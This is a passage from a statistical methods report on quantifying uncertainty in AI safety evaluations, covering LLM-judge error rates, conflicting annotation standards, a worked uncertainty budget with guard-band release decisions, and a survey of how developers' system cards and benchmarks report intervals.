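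ASSEBench shows how much an unclear standard can matter. It is the main dataset that Weng and colleagues used to test how judges respond to rewritten policies. Luo and colleagues built it from records of AI agents' actions, which five safety and security experts helped label as safe or unsafe. The experts marked a record as ambiguous if the potential harm was minor or speculative, if reasonable people could differ about it, or if the record did not show the agent's reasoning or what happened next.

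Annotators then relabelled the ambiguous records in the safety part of the dataset under two standards. Under the strict standard, a record is unsafe if the behaviour could plausibly lead to harm, even if harm is unlikely. Under the lenient standard, a record is safe unless the record itself plainly shows serious harm, an intention to cause harm or a breach of an explicit safety rule.

Of the 1,476 safety records, 835 (56.6%) are unsafe under the strict standard and 575 (39.0%) under the lenient one. The original labels marked 806 records as unsafe, which is much closer to the strict count. The gap between the standards varied greatly by type of task. For agents controlling devices, the unsafe rate was 79% under the strict standard and 33% under the lenient one, while for web browsing the rates were 65% and 63%. The overall gap of 17.6 points is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary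 test, because Luo and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous records when they selected the dataset.

The GUM lists an incomplete definition of the measurand as a source of uncertainty. If an evaluator published one unsafe rate for these records without naming the standard, readers would know only that the rate was between 39.0% and 56.6%. Treating all values in that range as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of 5.1 points, about four times the sampling error of 1.3 points. Adding records would reduce only the sampling error, but naming the standard would remove the 5.1-point uncertainty without new data.

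The choice of standard also changes which judge looks best. Luo and colleagues gave several models the same prompt template and compared their verdicts with both sets of labels:

| Judge | Accuracy, strict labels | Accuracy, lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the three under the strict standard and the least accurate under the lenient one. A judge's sensitivity and specificity are therefore valid only for the standard used to label the data, so an evaluator can't use error rates measured against strict labels to estimate the unsafe rate under the lenient standard.

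### What a forced choice leaves out

An annotator may consider both labels reasonable for the same response. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They attribute it to ambiguity, meaning missing context, and to vagueness, meaning imprecise concepts such as "toxic". Most evaluations still make annotators choose one label. They could instead ask for a response set, which contains every label the annotator considers reasonable.

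Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone are not enough to determine which labels annotators consider reasonable, unless the task tells annotators how to choose when they would accept more than one. Suppose that for one response, 10% of annotators accept only "unsafe", 60% accept only "safe" and 30% accept both. If those who accept both choose at random, 25% of the forced choices will be "unsafe". A second response, for which 25% accept only "unsafe" and 75% only "safe", gives the same result. But 40% of annotators consider "unsafe" reasonable for the first response and only 25% for the second, which matters under a strict policy.

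Model judges must make the same choice and may make it differently from people. The researchers ran eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, ten times per item, asking for both forced choices and response sets. They estimated how often a judge that chose the negative label would also include the positive one in its response set. For summary fluency, this ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. A judge and a person can therefore give a response different labels even when both would accept the same set of labels.

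Evaluators can choose the wrong judge if they measure its agreement with people's forced choices. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with these choices, while Mistral Small came seventh out of eight. But when the task was to decide which comments to filter out, Mistral Small matched people's decisions best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. Percent agreement, kappa and alpha all rely on forced choices, so evaluators can make the same mistake with any of them.

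The annotators in these datasets gave only forced choices, so the researchers simulated their response sets under a range of assumptions about how often annotators would have accepted the other label. The results show that forced choices can produce a badly wrong ranking, but not how often they do in practice.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling annotators how to resolve doubtful cases, for instance with a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that is impossible, they recommend collecting response sets. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small subset of items and use them to adjust the rest. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

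### When experts and the public disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured disagreement over safety with far more annotators than usual. They recruited 123 people in the United States, who all labelled the same 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They removed 19 people for careless work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 labels per conversation. Each person answered 16 questions about specific harms and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe.

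An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the public raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, only the expert label was "unsafe", and on 4% only the public label was, so the unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher under the expert labels.

With 104 labels per conversation, independent labelling mistakes have little effect on a majority vote, so they can't explain a gap this large. The experts, who also write rating guidelines, may have recognised violations that the public missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard than most people consider necessary. It is impossible to tell which from the labels alone. The conversations were deliberately provocative and came from an older chatbot, so the 26 points do not indicate the size of the gap in current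 safety tests.

### A judge's ignorance and a divided pool

A judge may be uncertain about a response because the experts it stands in for are divided, or because it can't reliably predict their labels. More expert labels reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. Lail proposes a way to separate the two. The judge predicts what share of experts would choose each label, and a statistical model fitted to existing labels estimates how many expert labels would be as informative as that prediction. The method then combines the prediction with any expert labels the response already has.

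Suppose the judge predicts that experts would split evenly on each of two responses, and each prediction counts as much as five human labels. The first response has no human labels, while the second has 40, also evenly split. The best estimate for both is that 50% of experts would say "unsafe", so entropy, the usual measure of total uncertainty, is the same for both. But the standard deviation of that estimate is 20 percentage points for the first response and 7 for the second, so the evaluator should buy labels for the first.

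Lail tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as the judge, had to predict each die's biases from a written description. The estimate of the judge's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with its actual error and at only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was useless as a guide to its accuracy, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the description made its predictions almost exactly right.

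Like the first test, the second did not involve safety. It used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people for how one sentence relates to the other. When Lail sent a tenth of the pairs for more labels, choosing them by the judge's estimated uncertainty from limited evidence removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well, because all the pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the judge. The test therefore confirms that labels should go to the pairs with the least evidence, but not that estimating the judge's uncertainty is necessary to find them.

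Responses chosen this way are not a random sample, so estimating an unsafe rate still takes a random audit.

### Four ways to use conflicting labels

Suppose five people label each of the 1,000 responses in the running example. All five call 15 responses unsafe, three call another 10 unsafe, two call another 30 unsafe, and nobody calls the other 945 unsafe. Suppose also that a strict standard would count all 40 contested responses as unsafe and a lenient one would count none of them.

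| Method | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% |
| Adjudication | One figure between 1.5% and 5.5% |
| Label distribution (average of all labels) | 3.3% |
| Separate lenient and strict rates | 1.5% and 5.5% |

A majority vote among five annotators removes most independent mistakes, because three people rarely make the same mistake on the same response. It also removes minority views, so a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

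In adjudication, a senior annotator or a panel chooses the final label for each response that annotators disagreed on. This can correct mistakes and expose gaps in the rubric, but the result depends on who adjudicates.

Label distributions preserve annotators' mistakes as well as minority views. If annotators mistakenly label 1% of safe responses as unsafe, the average unsafe rate can rise by almost one percentage point. Evaluators should therefore remove these mistakes before averaging the labels.

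Separate strict and lenient rates, each with its own written rule, show how much the result depends on the threshold for calling a response unsafe. Counting a response as unsafe whenever any annotator objects is a poor substitute for a strict rule. If five annotators each independently object to 1% of clearly safe responses by mistake, about 4.9% of those responses will get at least one objection.

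### Should there be one adjudicated standard?

The case for a single adjudicated standard is that a developer has to decide what its model may say. A written policy with an adjudicator gives every response one label, so the unsafe rate has a definite value that the developer can track from one model to the next. It also gives the judge a clear target. Adjudicators with specialist knowledge can answer questions that a public vote may get wrong, such as whether a chemical recipe would work. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation, to tell annotators how to resolve doubtful cases, also supports a single explicit rule.

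The objection to adjudication is that it can make a disputed choice look like a fact. A panel of the developer's staff may agree because they share their employer's view of acceptable risk. The published rate would then have a narrow error bar even though other reasonable standards would give very different rates. Readers who would apply a different standard can't calculate their own rate from the adjudicated one.

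The first argument is convincing for a developer's internal decisions, but it does not justify publishing only the adjudicated rate. In the example, only 40 of the 1,000 responses are contested. Relabelling them under both a strict and a lenient rule would add 80 labels to the 5,000 already collected.

The extra rates are particularly useful for comparing models. Suppose model A has an unsafe rate of 1.5% under the lenient standard and 5.5% under the strict one, while model B has rates of 2.0% and 3.0%. Model A is safer under the lenient standard and model B is safer under the strict one, which a single adjudicated rate for each model would not show.

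## A complete uncertainty budget worked with numbers

Once an evaluator has settled on one labelling standard, they can put the errors described so far into a single budget. In the running example, the judge flags 40 of 1,000 responses, or 4%. On a calibration set of 200 unsafe and 400 safe responses from earlier models, its sensitivity is 85% and its false positive rate is 2%. Correcting the flagged rate for these errors gives an unsafe rate of 2.4%. These figures and the limits chosen below are illustrative.

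### The measurand and the measurement model

A full statement of the measurand might be the percentage of the model's first responses that a majority of five trained annotators would label unsafe under the strict standard in version 2 of the developer's policy. The responses would come from version 3 of the model, run with its standard system prompt at a temperature of 1.0, on English prompts from the source that supplied the 1,000 test prompts.

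The judge does not appear in this sentence because it is only the instrument. An evaluator who used a different judge would estimate the same quantity.

The measurement model is the Rogan–Gladen correction with two extra terms:

unsafe rate = (p − F − d) / (S − F − d) + r

As before, p is the flagged rate, F is the false positive rate in the calibration set and S is the sensitivity. d is the difference between the judge's false positive rates on the new model and on the calibration set, and r corrects for errors in the reference labels. Both d and r are estimated to be zero, so they leave the 2.4% unchanged, but neither is known exactly. JCGM (2008) treats a voltmeter the same way. Repeated readings have a standard uncertainty of 12 microvolts, and the manufacturer's specification adds a correction of zero with an uncertainty of 8.7 microvolts, giving a combined standard uncertainty of 15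 microvolts.

Suppose the judge's false positive rate on earlier models ranged from 1% to 3%, so the evaluator sets limits of ±1 point on d. Suppose also that a second panel relabelled some responses under the same policy, and the evaluator concludes from the results that the choice of panel could move the rate by up to 0.5 points either way. Lee and colleagues' variance formula has no term for the panel effect, because they assume that people do not disagree or that a protocol has already resolved their disagreements.

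### The budget table

| Line | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (points) | Weight | Contribution to variance (points²) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Type A, 1,000 test responses | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.557 | 31% |
| False positive rate | Type A, 400 safe responses | 0.70 | −1.18 | 0.677 | 38% |
| Sensitivity | Type A, 200 unsafe responses | 2.52 | −0.03 | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| Transfer of the false positive rate | Type B, limits of ±1 point | 0.58 | −1.18 | 0.461 | 26% |
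| Reference labels | Type B, limits of ±0.5 points | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 5% |
| Combined | | 1.34 | | 1.784 | |

An evaluator can check any line without calculus by moving one input up and down by its standard uncertainty. Raising the false positive rate from 2.0% to 2.7% lowers the corrected rate to 1.58%, and lowering it to 1.3% raises the corrected rate to 3.23%. Half the difference is 0.82 points, which matches 0.70 × 1.18.

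The two lines about false positives make up almost two-thirds of the variance. As before, labelling additional safe responses reduces the uncertainty more than adding prompts does, but even with unlimited numbers of both, the two Type B lines would leave 0.74 points of uncertainty.

The budget has no line for how well the judge's sensitivity transfers to the new model, although the judge may well catch a different share of that model's harmful responses. Adding a line with limits of ±20 points on the sensitivity would raise the total only to 1.38 points. A much larger drop in sensitivity would matter, but a small extra line would not cover it, so an evaluator should check for such a drop with the audit of passed responses described earlier.

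### An interval that stays above zero

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 2.4% ± 2.7 points, or −0.3% to 5.1%, but a rate can't be negative. JCGM's supplement on Monte Carlo methods has a similar example from the calibration of a microwave power meter, where the loss being estimated can't be negative. The formula gives an interval from −96 to 296 millionths. Monte Carlo gives 0 to 367 millionths, so the formula's upper limit was also too low.

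For the safety rate, the program draws p, F and S from beta distributions based on uniform priors. It draws d and r uniformly between their limits and calculates the unsafe rate from the measurement model. About 5.5% of the draws come out negative and are discarded. The evaluator would report the mean of the remaining draws, 2.4%, as the unsafe rate, and their middle 95%, from 0.3% to 4.9%, as the 95% interval.

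Discarding negative draws guarantees that this lower limit is above zero, so the 0.3% lower limit is not evidence that the model ever responds harmfully. The shortest interval containing 95% of the remaining draws runs from 0% to about 4.5%. Either interval is acceptable if the evaluator names the method. The evaluator should also report the share of draws discarded, so that readers don't miss the warning sign of negative values.

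### Double counting

JCGM warns against counting the same effect twice. If an effect already contributes to the scatter of the observations, a separate Type B line should cover only the part of the effect that the scatter does not include.

Several sources of error from earlier sections therefore have no separate line in this budget. The 0.62 points for sampled responses already include the randomness of generation and any inconsistency in the judge's verdicts on those responses. The choice of judge and rubric wording also needs no line, as long as the evaluator used the same judge and wording for calibration and the test. A strict judge has a higher false positive rate, but the calibration set measures that rate and the correction subtracts it.

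This mistake can greatly inflate the combined uncertainty. In Messing's safety experiment, rewording the instructions moved one judge's rate by about 2.5 points. Adding a 2.5-point line with a weight of 1.20 would raise the combined uncertainty from 1.3 to 3.3 points, even though the evaluator has already corrected for that effect. The line would be justified if the developer had reworded the rubric or updated the judge after calibration, but recalibrating would be better.

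In other cases, the evaluator must replace a line in the budget. If the 1,000 prompts came from the 100 templates described earlier, the standard uncertainty for sampled responses would be 1.06 points instead of 0.62, and the total would be 1.69 points. Including both the 1.06 and the 0.62 would count the sampling of prompts twice.

A Type B limit can also cause double counting. Suppose the evaluator bases the transfer line on the false positive rates measured for five earlier models, which have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If each measurement used 400 safe responses, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The real variation between models is then about √(0.9² − 0.7²), or 0.57 points. Using 0.9 would count the sampling error of the earlier measurements as variation between models.

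### Which covariances matter

The first three lines come from separate groups of responses, so their sampling errors are independent. The errors would not be independent if people had labelled some of the test responses and the evaluator had also used those for calibration.

The errors in sensitivity and false positive rate could still share a cause. For example, a judge that is stricter than usual during calibration would have higher values of both. But sensitivity has so little weight that even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would leave the combined uncertainty between 1.29 and 1.38 points.

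A correlation between the two Type B lines is harder to rule out and harder to estimate. JCGM suggests repeating the calculation with trial values when nobody can quantify a correlation. A correlation of −0.9 between d and r would raise the total to 1.46 points, and +0.9 would lower it to 1.20, so the total is not very sensitive to this correlation either.

The most important covariance arises when an evaluator corrects several rates with one calibration set, because the rates then share its errors, just as resistors calibrated against one standard share that standard's error. JCGM's remedy is to include the shared calibration in the equation as a separate input, which avoids having to estimate a correlation.

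### Comparing two models

Suppose the evaluator sends the same 1,000 prompts to a second model and the judge flags 55 of its responses. The corrected rates are 2.4% and 4.2%. Writing the false positive rate as a shared input shows that it cancels:

gap = (p₂ − F)/J − (p₁ − F)/J = (p₂ − p₁)/J

The raw gap is 1.5 points, so the corrected gap is 1.5/0.83, or 1.8 points. Fiedler derives the variance that goes with this formula:

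Var(gap) = V / (nJ²) + gap² × [F(1 − F)/m₀ + S(1 − S)/m₁] / J²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' verdicts on the same prompt, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe calibration responses. The calibration term is 0.003 points² here because an error in J only rescales a small gap.

V depends on how often the judge flags both models on the same prompt. Suppose it does so for 25 prompts, leaving 15 where it flags only the first model and 30 where it flags only the second. The uncertainty of the gap then depends on what the evaluator takes into account:

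| Treatment of the two rates | Standard uncertainty of the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| First three budget lines, treated as independent for each model | 1.63 |
| Shared calibration errors cancel | 1.15 |
| Shared calibration errors cancel and prompts are paired | 0.81 |
| As above, plus a separate transfer error of up to ±1 point for each model | 1.25 |

With a standard uncertainty of 0.81 points and a coverage factor of 2, the gap is between 0.2 and 3.4 points, so the first model appears safer. This conclusion assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. If its false positive rate can differ from the calibration value by up to 1 point, separately for each model, the interval widens to −0.7 to 4.3 points and the ranking is uncertain. If the two models were equally safe, false positive rates of 2% for the first and 3.5% for the second would produce nearly the whole gap.

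The formula can make the error much larger, as it did in Fiedler's results on engineering questions. The true accuracy gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 was 1.2 points in Gemma's favor, but the gap was 9.3 points in the raw verdicts from Mistral Large, the judge. Dividing by a J of about 0.45, measured on Qwen's answers, increased the estimate to 20.8 points, with an interval from 12.2 to 31.9.

The recommended check on ΔJ, the difference in J between the models, did not clearly reveal the problem, because its interval included zero. The judge accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, a statistically clear difference. It also accepted somewhat more of Gemma's correct answers, which partly offset the effect on J. When harm is rare, evaluators should therefore compare false positive rates as well as J. Switching to PPI++ with shared calibration would not help, since Fiedler proves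 that it reduces to the same formula.

### Testing a limit with a guard band

Suppose the developer has promised to release the model only if its unsafe rate is at most 4%. The estimate of 2.4% is below the limit, but the interval extends above it. JCGM (2012), a guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a specification, describes several rules for such cases.

Under simple acceptance, the evaluator compares the estimate with the limit, and the model passes. The guide also calls this "shared risk", because both parties accept the consequences of a wrong decision. When the estimate is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%, so the parties usually agree on a maximum uncertainty beforehand.

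Guarded acceptance is stricter. The evaluator moves the pass mark below the limit by a margin called a guard band, which is a multiple of the uncertainty. If the possible values are roughly normal, the probability that the unsafe rate is below 4% is:

Φ((4 − 2.41)/1.34) = Φ(1.19) = 88%

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Monte Carlo draws give about 90%. The remaining 10–12% is the consumer's risk, the probability that a model that passes is really over the limit. Keeping this risk at 5% or less requires a guard band of 1.64 standard uncertainties, or 2.2 points. The pass mark is then 1.8%, so the model fails. With this budget, it would have passed with at most 35 flags. The test by Feng and colleagues, which counts only the first three lines, would have put the cutoff at 37.

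Failing this test doesn't show that the model exceeds the limit. To show that with the same confidence, the evaluator would need a guard band on the other side of the limit and an estimate above 6.2%. An estimate of 2.4% is between the two thresholds, so the evaluator can't conclude with that confidence that the model meets the limit or that it exceeds it. JCGM's example of the second kind of guard band is speed enforcement. If a radar gun has a relative standard uncertainty of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, an officer should issue a ticket only at about 107 km/h or more to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. The choice of rule depends on who has the burden of proof. A promise to release only safe models puts that burden on the developer, so guarded acceptance is the natural choice.

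Setting a separate limit for each hazard creates more chances for a false decision. Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2020), in *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, show that for products with several regulated components, such as a cold medicine or an alloy, the total risk of a false decision can be significant even if the risk for each component is acceptable. If a model passes ten hazard limits, each with an independent 5% risk that the true rate exceeds the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. A shared judge would correlate these risks, and Kuselman and colleagues warn that the effect of correlation is hard to predict.

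### A better use of 600 labels

The budget so far uses 600 human labels, all on responses from earlier models. Spending them on the new model's own responses gives a much better result. In the two-part design, people label all 40 flagged responses and 560 of the 960 passed ones, chosen at random. Suppose they confirm 20 of the flags and find 2 unsafe responses among the passes. Each labelled pass stands for 960/560, or 1.71, passes:

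unsafe rate = (20 + 1.71 × 2) / 1,000 = 2.3%

Sampling 1,000 responses contributes 0.229 points² to the variance, and leaving 400 passes unlabelled adds 0.024. The standard uncertainty is √0.253, or 0.50 points, compared with 1.11 for the first three lines of the original budget. Labelling the other 400 passes would reduce the uncertainty only to 0.48 points.

The lines for false positives, sensitivity and transfer disappear, because the estimate no longer uses the judge's error rates. The judge only determines which responses people are most likely to label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for monitoring online content that uses a risk score in the same way. The score affects which items the system samples but never serves as a label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

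The budget still includes the reference labels line, which brings the combined uncertainty to 0.58 points. With only two misses found, the distribution of possible values is skewed, so a Monte Carlo calculation is again safer than the formula. It gives an interval from about 1.5% to 3.9% and a 98% probability that the unsafe rate is below 4%. The model now passes the guarded test, which was previously inconclusive with the same number of labels.

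Labelling every flag follows the earlier principle that people should label more of the doubtful responses, which survey statisticians call Neyman's rule. Under this rule, the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, which is 0.5 for the flags and about 0.06 for the passes. With 40 flags and 960 passes, the products are 20 and 58, so about a quarter of the labels should go to the flags. If the total is above roughly 160 labels, that quarter is more than 40, so people should label every flag and use the remaining labels for passes.

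*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of toxicity labels on online comments, compared a stratified design based on Neyman's rule with uniform sampling. Coverage fell below 90% in 47 of the tested settings with uniform sampling, but in only 12 with the stratified design. In the running example, labelling 600 of the 1,000 responses completely at random would give a standard uncertainty of 0.57 points with the judge and 0.63 without it.

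A safety evaluator should mix the 40 flags with the 560 passes before labelling, because annotators who knew that a response had been flagged might look harder for harm. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also kept the judge's verdicts from its raters. It sampled responses by verdict, labelled small groups in full, and reweighted the results to correct a rate the judge had measured.

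The two-part design would need 3,000 labels for five models, whereas the original calibration set can serve all five if the budget includes a transfer line. Labelling only the flags also takes much less work. The 40-label check described earlier, which uses the sensitivity from other models, already has a standard uncertainty of about 0.53 points, so the other 560 labels add little precision. They do provide evidence about the responses that the judge passed, so the evaluator no longer has to assume that the judge catches 85% of the new model's harm.

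### Guesses in the budget

Two of the five lines in the original budget are based on the evaluator's judgement. A critic could object that ±1 point is no better justified than ±2, and that mixing such guesses with measured quantities makes the total look more rigorous than it is. The critic would prefer that the evaluator report the sampling error and mention the other problems in words.

Omitting a line, as this alternative does, treats its uncertainty as zero. An evaluator who leaves out the transfer line claims that the judge has exactly the same false positive rate on the new model as on the old ones, which is a stronger claim than ±1 point and has less support. JCGM warns that leaving out meaningful sources of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets a specification.

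The critic is right that readers need to know how much the guesses matter. A sensitivity table answers this by recalculating the result with different limits:

| Change to the original budget | Combined uncertainty (points) | Probability that the unsafe rate is below 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 88% |
| Transfer line omitted | 1.15 | 92% |
| Transfer limits of ±2 points | 1.78 | 81% |
| Reference labels line omitted | 1.30 | 89% |
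| Reference label limits of ±1 point | 1.43 | 87% |
| Both Type B lines omitted | 1.11 | 92% |

None of these changes raises the probability to 95%, so the model fails the guarded test whatever the evaluator assumes about transfer and labels. It also fails under the critic's preferred budget, which removes both guesses.

In the comparison between the two models, the first appears safer if there is no transfer error, but transfer limits wider than about ±0.4 points would make the interval for the gap include zero. The ranking then depends on the transfer error, which nobody has measured, so the evaluator should either collect labels from both models or leave the ranking open. In the two-part design, only the limits for reference-label error are still a guess. The model would still pass if those limits were ±1 point, but not if they were ±1.5.

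The evaluator should also set the limits before seeing the flagged rate, because the decision rule creates an incentive to adjust them. Narrow limits help a model pass under guarded acceptance, while wide limits protect the developer if a regulator acts only on clear evidence that the model exceeds the permitted rate.

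## A survey of how safety reports state uncertainty

Readers of a safety report have only what the developer published, while an evaluator who builds an uncertainty budget knows how many responses the judge scored and how people checked its verdicts. To rebuild any part of the budget, readers need the number of prompts and responses, the judge's identity and error rates, and an interval with a defined meaning.

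A missing item doesn't prove that the developer skipped the analysis. For example, the section on harmful requests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 card for most of the method, and other details may exist only in internal records. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* has a similar limit. It compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how safe the models are.

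The table shows what was reported alongside the results of four tests. In one, Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to try to extract harmful information from Fable 5.1, and Anthropic published the outcome.

| Test | Size | What decides the verdict | Judge's error rates | Interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, single harmful requests | No count; 16 policy areas, seven languages | Unnamed grader | No | Yes, as an undefined ± | Probably sampled responses |
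| Gray Swan's attack on Fable 5.1 | 200 queries | Unnamed grader | No | No | Nothing |
| Messing's AILuminate experiment | 141 items, 50,760 verdicts | Three named judges | No | Yes | Items, rubric wording, some judge effects |
| *ScopeBench* | 30 tasks, 180 restricted runs per model | A hidden code, then Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | Yes | Tasks, runs and the audit's sampling error |

Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on November 9.

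### What a plus-or-minus figure covers

Anthropic gives a ± figure for most of its harmlessness rates but doesn't define it beside the results. For the 300 election prompts mentioned earlier, the figure matches a 95% interval from the usual formula. If the main harmful-request table uses the same formula, we can estimate from the ± how many independent responses went into each rate. The last column gives the estimate if the ± is one standard error instead.

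| Model and setting | Harmless rate | Implied responses, 95% interval | Implied responses, one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 3,600 | 950 |
| Fable 5.1, consumer app | 99.53% ± 0.08 | 28,000 | 7,300 |
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 26,000 | 6,700 |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% ± 0.16 | 53,000 | 14,000 |

The implied sample size for Opus 5 is about 15 times that for Fable 5.1 in the same setting. Anthropic pools results with and without extended thinking for models that offer both, while Fable 5.1 always uses it, but pooling two settings would only double the sample size. Anthropic may have run fewer prompts on Fable 5.1, or it may have calculated the ± for that model differently, for instance from the variation between groups of prompts. The results section doesn't include enough detail to tell which explanation is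 right.

Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5. The two ± figures combine to 0.75 points, and sampling error of that size can't explain the gap. But the section gives no error rates for the grader, so the ± figures probably leave out the judge lines of the budget. Those lines matter here because most of the gap comes from the conservatively graded responses about illegal drugs.

In the consumer app, Fable 5 scored 99.54% and Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%. Anthropic's table puts the highest rate in bold and underlines the next, although this 0.01-point difference is about a tenth of its own margin of error. Anthropic is more careful in the text. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time (± 6 points) and its predecessor Mythos 5 89% of the time (± 5), and Anthropic describes such results as within the margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)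 for Claude Opus 5.5 uses the same phrase for a small drop in election-integrity scores. The phrase is accurate but easy to misread as "no change", when the child safety figures are also compatible with Fable 5.1 being almost 13 points worse.

A new test of influence operations shows why it matters how an interval is calculated. Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios, such as creating networks of fictitious citizens, and generated ten conversations from each. At a hypothetical 90% rate of appropriate behavior across the 160 conversations, the standard error would be 2.4 percentage points if the conversations were independent and 7.5 points if all ten from a scenario always had the same outcome. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, wrote the simulated user's messages in every conversation, so neither figure would include the effect of using a different simulated user.

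Anthropic also retests or restates earlier models when it updates an evaluation, so each table compares models on the same version. It warns against comparing multi-turn scores across risk areas, because each area has its own rubric. For a test in which an automated attacker seeks help with cyberattacks, it upgraded one of the graders, reran four models, and standardised on eight runs per model to narrow the error bars.

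### Counts, comparisons and words

A report that gives raw counts lets readers calculate an interval themselves. Gray Swan's attacker tried 100 harmful queries and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. It extracted useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones, which gives 95% Wilson intervals of 0% to 3.7% and 0.6% to 7.0%. These intervals account for the choice of queries but not for the choice of attacker or any grading errors.

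The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's review found that four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model, and that Fable 5.1 alone produced none. The count is therefore 11, 4 or 0, depending on whether success means a candidate break, a working exploit, or a working exploit produced by Fable 5.1 alone. Dividing any of these counts by 6,500 would give a tiny rate with little meaning, because the requests were steps in attacks on a limited set of tasks.

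OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no sample size or interval for either figure. Even with only 50 independent requests per model, the gap of 32.5 points would be about four standard errors, so the sample size matters much less here than where the attacks came from. If the testers had developed the attacks against the older model, its refusal rate would be lower than on fresh attacks, and an interval for sampling error would not show this.

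Developers also express uncertainty in words. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. Anthropic called one result for Mythos 5.1, which shares Fable 5.1's weights, inconclusive. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safety training scored within the range for a higher risk tier, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people.

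Such statements can cover problems that nobody knows how to quantify, but they don't tell readers how much a result could change before the developer would act differently. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about biological risk in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the newer model's system card. The scores rose and Anthropic decided that the model remained below the next threshold, but Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed it. Without a stated limit, a reader can't apply a guard band, even with a complete uncertainty budget. Anthropic defines these thresholds by what a model enables people to do, such as replacing rare experts, so no single rate could determine whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic could still state in advance which results would count as evidence of crossing.

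### What benchmarks account for

Messing surveyed six widely used benchmarks to see which sources of variation their published uncertainty includes. AILuminate is the only safety benchmark among them.

| Benchmark | Choice of items | Prompt wording | Temperature | Judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI | No | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| AILuminate | Yes | No | No | Uses several judges | No |
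| AlpacaEval | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes | No | No | Not applicable | No |

MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI test knowledge, programming and abstract puzzle solving, and a program can check their answers. Chatbot Arena relies on people's votes. That leaves only AILuminate and AlpacaEval with a judge model whose errors could affect the results, and neither separates the uncertainty due to the judge from other sources.

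AILuminate uses several judges, but readers can't tell from an average of their verdicts how far the judges disagreed. The entry for items is also less clear than it looks, because Messing's note to the table names AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena as publishing intervals for the choice of items, but not AILuminate. Messing is affiliated with MLCommons, the consortium that produces AILuminate, so the survey is partly an insider's criticism. The survey covers six prominent benchmarks, mostly about capabilities, so it provides little evidence of how often safety reports in general include intervals. A supplement extends it to 13 benchmarks.

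None of the columns covers how many configurations a developer tried before choosing which result to publish. Messing simulated a developer who runs ten configurations and reports the best. On data from a political ideology experiment, reporting the best result raised the expected score by 0.26 on a five-point scale. In a parallel simulation based on the safety verdicts, the gain was about 6 percentage points. Averaging over five wordings and three judges cut the gain on the ideology data by 46%.

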